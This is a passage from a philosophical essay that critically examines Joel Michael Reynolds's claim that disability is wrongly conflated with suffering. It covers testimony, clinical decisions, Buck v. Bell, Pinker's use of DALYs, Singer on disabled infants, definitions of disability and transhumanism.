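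This seems right, but Reynolds's evidence about life after amputation is weaker than it should be. Reynolds cites Kennedy and Rogers (2000) for the finding that depression is common in the first year or more and that many people later come to enjoy their new lives. That study followed people with spinal cord injuries, not amputees. It supports the general point that the early months are a poor guide to later years. But many people who lose a lower leg walk again with a prosthesis, and many have phantom pain in the missing limb. Reynolds concedes in a footnote that nerve pain could make a life go worse, and such pain is not rare among amputees.

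The distinction between an event and a life doesn't fully answer Campbell and Mosquera either. Decades of solitary confinement are a way of living, and they would surely change a person's values, yet people who have never been in prison can tell that such a life is bad. So Paul still needs a way to determine which lives outsiders can judge. Reynolds does show that the horror of an amputation is not enough by itself to conclude that outsiders can judge life after it.

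Reynolds thinks people should in general avoid amputations, buses and sharks, even if life after an accident may be good. This is their reply to the objection that their view leaves no reason to avoid accidents, and no need for pedestrian crossings. They say the argument concerns the life afterwards, but they do not say much about why people should avoid accidents. The panel studies suggest a reason. In Oswald and Powdthavee's small group of people disabled by accidents, life satisfaction fell by nearly two points, and two years later people had recovered only slightly more than half of the loss. Years of distress are worth avoiding even if one eventually recovers. A philosopher who agrees with Elizabeth Barnes that being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off can accept this, because it is a reason not to *become* disabled and does not imply that someone born without a leg has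 a worse life.

### Whom to believe

Reynolds concludes that anyone who accepts Paul's account has a duty to refrain from sweeping judgments about experiences that would transform them, and a duty to defer to people who have had those experiences and to learn from them and from careful research. A sighted person who wears a blindfold for an afternoon, for example, learns very little about being blind, because a blind person's brain and habits have adjusted to living without sight.

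Deferring to disabled people's testimony can be difficult. Suppose a man paralysed two weeks ago says his life is no longer worth living. He has some experience of paralysis and his doctor has none, yet Reynolds wants the doctor to assess his claim in light of what people say after years of living with it. The evidence on emotional recovery supports this. But a doctor who tells him he will feel differently later is also discounting a disabled patient's testimony, and may be wrong about him, since not everybody recovers.

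Disabled people may also be unable to judge what life without their disability is like. If people cannot know what a way of living is like without having tried it, then a woman who has never walked cannot know what, if anything, she is missing. She can still say that her life is good, which is enough to refute someone who calls it horrible.

Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, and that if a satisfied fool disagreed with Socrates, it was because the fool knew only his own side of the question. But Socrates had presumably never been a fool, so he fails Mill's test too. He was judging from outside, much like the person in the blindfold. People who become disabled as adults come closer to meeting the test because they have lived both ways. Even they are not neutral judges if, as Paul would expect, becoming disabled changed what they value.

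If Mill's fool has an intellectual disability, as Reynolds thinks, he may also have trouble explaining his side. In *Disability and Social Epistemology*, Reynolds and Timpe discuss people who cannot speak for themselves or find it difficult. They draw on the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who argues that those who care for such a person can learn things about them that strangers cannot. But carers can mistake their own wishes for the other person's. Even a plain answer may need interpreting. Some autistic people, for instance, first respond to any break in routine with an automatic "no", and only someone who knows them well can tell when they have made up their minds.

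It also matters who asks the question. Reynolds and Timpe cite a study of real conversations in which autistic adults disclosed more about themselves to autistic partners than to non-autistic ones. An outsider who sincerely wants to defer to disabled people's accounts may therefore hear less than an insider would.

### Decisions in the clinic

In the webinar that Catholic Health World covered, Reynolds described a woman with intellectual disabilities in Pendleton, Oregon, who needed a ventilator early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Her doctor refused to give her one, citing her "low quality of life". After threats of lawsuits, she was moved to another hospital, where she received proper care and recovered. The doctor's judgment would have had to be extremely reliable to justify letting her die, and there is little reason to think it was.

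Reynolds has written about such decisions in several co-authored papers. *From the Eyeball Test to the Algorithm*, a 2022 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is about quality of life and disability status in surgery. The "eyeball test" is a surgeon's quick impression of whether a patient is fit for an operation. The article presents an argument rather than an experiment. Using a formula instead of the surgeon's impression would make decisions more consistent, but if the formula gives patients lower scores for being disabled, it will also apply the same prejudice more consistently.

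*Impact of Physical Disability on Transplant Candidacy* (2025) reports a survey of transplant professionals at several institutions. Quality-of-life judgments are especially risky in transplant decisions because organs are scarce, so a committee can turn down a disabled patient without appearing to think her life is not worth saving. A survey can show what professionals think about such patients, but researchers would need records of real decisions to find out how many are denied a transplant because of those views.

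In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Reynolds and two co-authors argued that health AI poses distinct harms for disabled people as well as potential benefits. A harm could arise if developers train a system on past treatment decisions, some of which doctors made the way the doctor in Oregon did. The system may then recommend the same thing without mentioning quality of life. But software that helps a patient with unusual speech make herself understood could give her more say in her treatment.

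A 2026 paper by Reynolds and Michael Pottash is about a guide that clinicians use when they talk to seriously ill patients. The guide has included a question about which abilities are so critical that the patient can't imagine living without them. Reynolds and Pottash argue that asking this is misguided. Someone who has always walked may well answer "walking", and a doctor may later take that answer as a reason to stop treatment. But many people who once couldn't imagine living without walking now live without it.

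## Does welfare-maximizing ethics mistake disability for suffering?

According to welfare-maximizing theories such as utilitarianism, people should bring about as much well-being as possible. Followers of these theories must estimate how well different lives go, and someone who wrongly thinks disability means suffering could reach terrible conclusions. Reynolds believes people have reached such conclusions, and writes that the ableist conflation needs only "minimal alteration" to support eugenics.

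The alteration adds the premise that politics and ethics aim to maximize flourishing, partly by reducing harm and relieving suffering. Reynolds says people across the political spectrum typically support this idea. The four claims lead to the conclusion that disability brings suffering. Adding this premise to them seems to imply that individuals and the state may in certain cases end or curtail disabled people's lives.

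That conclusion needs more premises. Suppose the rest of a man's life will contain 30 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Killing him would prevent both, leaving the world 20 units worse off. A maximizer has a reason to end his life only if the bad in it outweighs the good and nothing else, such as better pain relief, would help more. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would have a reason to kill him anyway, but would have the same reason to kill almost everybody.

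The argument also needs a premise about rights. Most people who want the government to promote flourishing treat it as one aim among several, and think the government may not kill or sterilize citizens to achieve it. Strict utilitarians treat flourishing as the only fundamental aim, but their view is much less popular. So the added premise that the government should promote flourishing is widely accepted only in a form too weak to justify eugenics.

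### *Buck v. Bell*

Reynolds's example of the eugenic argument is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. The court described Buck, her mother and her small daughter as "feeble minded". Only one justice dissented. According to the website Teaching American History, almost 70,000 people were sterilized in the United States.

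In *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. (1927) argued mainly from the burden on the public. He reasoned that if the state can ask its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare, it can demand a smaller sacrifice from people who "sap the strength of the State". He compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination. He did not say that Buck was in pain, and he said that people in her position often do not feel the sacrifice as one. The lower court had found that sterilization would promote her own welfare as well as society's. The Virginia law suggests that her welfare here meant release from the institution, since legislators thought that people who could no longer have children might safely leave and support themselves.

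Holmes's opinion therefore illustrates the sacrifice of a disabled person to the public good better than it illustrates the confusion of disability with suffering. Reynolds comes close to acknowledging this when he explains that for Holmes the reproduction of the "unfit" was a harm against the state. But the conflation concerns pain and suffering that disabled people themselves supposedly undergo. A judge who thought Buck was happy could have signed the same opinion. To change his mind, someone would have had to persuade him that the state may not use her body for other people's benefit.

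### Devaluing a disability

Reynolds also criticises Allen Buchanan and his three co-authors, who think disabilities harm people even when they cause no suffering. They were not defending anything like Holmes's opinion.

Reynolds asks how they know this. One common answer, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), is that disability is likely to restrict a person's options, and restricted options are bad for people, so disability is likely to be bad for them. For instance, a deaf woman cannot enjoy a symphony, whether or not she minds.

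The argument is weaker than it looks, though not because it confuses disability with pain. The philosophers Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman point out that people can get most of the important goods in more than one way. The deaf woman may get as much from painting as her neighbour gets from music, and nobody has time for every art. She may still be less secure, which is a real disadvantage but possibly a small one. If the only gallery in town closes, her neighbour can still go to concerts, but she has no such alternative.

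Reynolds also objects to the claim by Buchanan and his colleagues that they devalue disabilities because they value the people who have them. Reynolds calls this distinction between disabilities and people "patently specious", since disability shapes who people are and many disabled people are proud of it.

The distinction seems to hold in some cases. A campaigner against landmines can want fewer people to lose their legs without valuing amputees less than anyone else. Reynolds's objection is more persuasive about Deaf people who regard themselves as a linguistic minority. If someone told Welsh speakers that he valued them equally but hoped there would be fewer of them, they would have reason to feel insulted. The insult doesn't prove that he counts their interests for less, but he has misjudged what their language means to them. In *How Not to End Disability* (2002), Richards defends using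 genetics to reduce disability but still thinks Buchanan and his colleagues dismissed the charge of unequal value too quickly.

### Pinker's lost years

The psychologist Steven Pinker is a more promising target for Reynolds. In a 2015 Boston Globe article, *The moral imperative for bioethics*, Pinker told bioethicists to get out of the way of medical research. He warned that delaying an effective treatment by even a year could mean "death, suffering, or disability for millions of people". Reynolds concedes that Pinker does not call disability a kind of suffering here, but objects that Pinker lists the three together as things nobody wants.

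Pinker's list shows that he thinks disability is bad, but not that he thinks it is painful. Different kinds of harm can appear on the same list, as fire and flood do in an insurance policy.

Reynolds finds clearer evidence in Pinker's use of the Global Burden of Disease project. The project estimated that the world lost 2.5 billion years in 2010 to early death and disability. Pinker infers that about a third of potential human life and flourishing "goes to waste". Reynolds concludes that Pinker understands disability as constitutive or even consuming pain.

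The project's unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. Researchers add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a health problem, after multiplying the years lived with the problem by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (a state equivalent to death). If a woman lives for 40 years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies 10 years early, she loses 0.2 × 40 = 8 years to disability and 10 to early death, or 18 DALYs.

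The project counts any loss of health as "disability", however brief, including migraines and a week of flu. Early deaths accounted for more than two-thirds of the 2.5 billion years, and low back pain was the largest cause of disability. So much of what the project calls disability is pain, and Pinker could treat it as a terrible loss without confusing the two. His own examples are also diseases, such as cancer and Alzheimer's. These points weaken Reynolds's reading considerably.

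Pinker does make a different mistake, which is to treat lost health as lost flourishing without giving a reason. For the 2010 weights, researchers asked members of the public which of two imaginary people was healthier, not which had the better life. If the woman in the example thought those 40 years were splendid, it would be odd to tell her that a fifth of her flourishing had gone to waste.

### Singer on disabled infants

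The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks it is sometimes right to end a disabled infant's life. He told Big Think that parents and doctors should decide whether an infant lives, using the fullest possible information about its condition. If they decide that it should not live, he thinks they should be allowed to make sure it dies swiftly and humanely. According to *Bioethicist Peter Singer doubles down*, from the anti-abortion group Live Action, he later repeated that parents of severely disabled infants should sometimes have this option.

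Part of Singer's case applies to all newborns. In an FAQ reproduced by Progress Pond, he defines a "person" as a being who can anticipate the future and have desires about it. He thinks killing such a being is generally worse than killing one with no sense of existing over time, and that newborns have no such sense. This premise about the wrongness of killing is not among the four claims, and it has nothing to do with disability.

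Disability matters to Singer's argument because it can affect the parents' attitudes and the child's prospects. In an interview quoted in the National Council on Disability's *NCD Response to Controversial Peter Singer Interview* (2015), he describes an infant with such severe bleeding in the brain that it would never recognise its mother or interact with anyone. He says doctors already turn off the respirator in such cases, probably because the parents would face a terrible burden and the child would have "no quality of life". He is describing a life without the things that make life good, not a life of pain. Even a hostile essay from the Institute for Social Ecology points out that many of the infants he discusses would not be suffering.

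Singer's discussion of haemophilia, a disorder in which blood does not clot properly, is more troubling. Peped's *4.1 Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability* (2012) reprints part of it from Singer's book *Practical Ethics*. Singer considers the "total view", on which only the total amount of happiness matters, not who has it. Suppose a baby with haemophilia can expect 60 units of happiness. If he died, his parents would have another child, who could expect 70. On the total view, killing him would be right if it had no bad effects on anyone else, because it would add 10 units. Singer accepts that the total view treats infants as replaceable, and argues that its implications are less bizarre than they seem.

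The baby in this example can expect a happy life. Someone who knew exactly what living with haemophilia was like could still reach the same conclusion, provided the next child would be slightly happier. The argument would also apply to a healthy baby with a gloomy temperament, if doctors could detect that temperament. Correcting mistaken beliefs about disability would therefore not be enough to answer the argument, and a critic has to deny that a larger total of happiness can justify killing a child.

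Such corrections matter more when parents ask whether their child's life would be worth living. Singer says parents should have the fullest possible information. If so, they should hear from people who have grown up with the condition, or from the families of those who cannot speak for themselves. Reynolds could use Singer's own standard to criticise the many actual decisions made without this testimony.

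### Is disability bad by definition?

Some philosophers include a loss of well-being in their definition of "disability." In *Disability*, Savulescu and Kahane (2011) define it as any stable physical or psychological property that significantly reduces a person's well-being in given circumstances. They exclude reductions caused by other people's prejudice.

On this definition, disability is always bad for the person who has it, but which conditions count is an open question. Savulescu and Kahane think deafness is usually a disability, since deaf people miss music and may miss alarms, but that it may be a trivial one for someone in a well-resourced deaf community. They think *hearing* could be a disability for deaf adults whose plans depend on being deaf. They doubt that the most common form of dwarfism lowers quality of life much, apart from the effects of prejudice. Everyone has disabilities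 on this definition, since it includes conditions such as asthma and short-sightedness, and poor impulse control may be a far worse disability than a missing arm.

Savulescu and Kahane can hardly be guilty of the conflation, because they refuse to infer from a diagnosis that someone is badly off. They also leave open whether to change the person or the surroundings, depending on what is cheapest, safest, easiest and most just. But they define disability as something that reduces well-being, which can lead to a different confusion. A reader may accept that disabilities in this sense reduce well-being and then apply the claim to her blind neighbour, who may not be disabled in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the definition aside partly because people ordinarily see no contradiction in calling a disability harmless.

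Elizabeth Barnes argues that disability makes a person physically non-standard but does not "by itself or automatically" make her worse off (quoted in Hiller 2023, *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*). This is her mere-difference view. On the opposing "bad-difference" view, disability would be bad for people even if society fully accommodated them. *Disability minority difference* (Barnes 2009) explains the contrast by comparing disability to race. On the view Barnes favours, a disabled person has a minority body much as an African-American belongs to a minority race, and neither is inferior for that reason. Barnes's book is about physical disabilities, and she accepts that some of them make some people's lives worse.

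The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that if each disability were neutral, having all of them together would be neutral too, which he finds impossible to believe. But how much a disability harms someone can depend on her other abilities. Blindness might do a person little harm while she can hear and touch, and a great deal if she can do neither.

Other critics say that if disability were neutral, causing it would be permissible. Reynolds replies on Barnes's behalf that her view implies only that causing disability is not wrong in every case. A man who deliberately blinds a stranger interferes with the stranger's life without consent, which is reason enough to condemn him, even setting aside the distress of going blind.

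In *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (2017), Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo distinguish four interpretations of the claim that disability is typically bad for people, and argue that all four are false. They think most disabilities are neutral in themselves, but that their effects vary too much to support a simple generalisation. They add that it is often impossible to know how a disabled person's life would have gone without the disability.

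Hiller answers with an analogy to smoking. Nobody can be sure that a particular smoker would have avoided cancer by not smoking, but large studies can still show that smoking causes cancer. After reviewing the research, Hiller concludes that disability lowers well-being on average and that ableism probably does not explain the whole difference. He also concludes that disabled people in wealthy countries typically lead good lives. In *The Complicated but Plain Relationship of Intellectual Disability and Well-being*, Gould replies to Campbell and Stramondo that intellectual disability in particular does tend to make people worse off.

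Hiller disagrees with Campbell and Stramondo less than it appears. Suppose a condition makes 40 percent of people worse off, makes 40 percent better off and leaves 20 percent as they were. The condition is then not usually bad for people, but its average effect is still negative if the losses are larger than the gains. A health minister may need to know that average, while a doctor treating one patient needs to know how the condition affects that patient.

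### A better-informed utilitarian

A utilitarian can accept all of this. If well-being consists of pleasant experiences or satisfied desires, disabled people's reports about their own lives are some of the best evidence of it, and those reports may change what a utilitarian recommends. Suppose a city can pay either for a treatment that restores some movement to ten paralysed people or for station lifts that a thousand wheelchair users need. An official who assumes that paralysis is misery will probably choose the treatment. If she asks wheelchair users and learns that their main problem is being stuck at home, she will probably choose the lifts.

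A welfare maximizer can therefore drop the conflation without giving up her theory. But disability advocates would still have reason to object to some of what she recommends. Suppose Ann, who is disabled, and Beth, who is not, both need the last ventilator, and each would live another ten years with it. Accurate surveys rate Ann's quality of life at 0.95 and Beth's at 1. Saving Ann produces 9.5 units of welfare and saving Beth produces 10, so a strict maximizer saves Beth. If hospitals always decided this way, a difference too small for anyone to notice in daily life would determine who died.

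Some health economists and ethicists have proposed counting every year of life equally, whatever its quality. A utilitarian could support this rule by arguing that quality-of-life scores are unreliable, or that disabled people would otherwise be afraid of hospitals. But the utilitarian would then be protecting Ann because the rule has good effects, whereas many advocates think Ann has an equal claim to the ventilator whatever the effects. They would still disagree even if everyone knew exactly how happy Ann was.

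### Ending suffering and ending disability

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limitations. Reynolds makes the broader accusation that they typically seek the "total eradication" of disability as a central goal and rarely think critically about the term. The 2017 article cites the *Transhumanist FAQ* of Humanity+, an international transhumanist organisation, as evidence for the goal.

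The FAQ supports this only in part. Its definition of transhumanism mentions eliminating ageing and greatly enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, but not disability. It condemns the coercive eugenics of the twentieth century and says reproductive decisions should be left to parents. But it also says that parents arguably have a moral responsibility to use safe genetic methods to have healthy children. If most parents did so, many disabilities would become rare, so Reynolds has some reason to worry. In *A world of difference*, Levin (2023) makes the related criticism that the welfarist definition of disability gives prospective parents a moral mandate to maximize their children's capacities.

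Still, transhumanists think everyone's body could be greatly improved, so they do not treat the standard human body as the ideal. This distinguishes their view from ordinary ableism, although it may not reassure someone who likes her non-standard body as it is.

The philosopher David Pearce, who co-founded the organisation that became Humanity+, instead aims mainly to abolish suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using biotechnology to do this for all sentient life, including animals. He wants people to live on "gradients of bliss", where dips in happiness would serve the useful functions that pain serves now.

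Pearce's project would end some disabilities, such as chronic pain and severe depression, but under it a blind woman could remain blind and enjoy every day of her life. If doctors cured all blindness, deafness and paralysis, people would still suffer from grief, loneliness and toothache. Congenital insensitivity to pain is itself a disability. People who have it can burn a hand or walk on a broken ankle without noticing, and some die young from their injuries.
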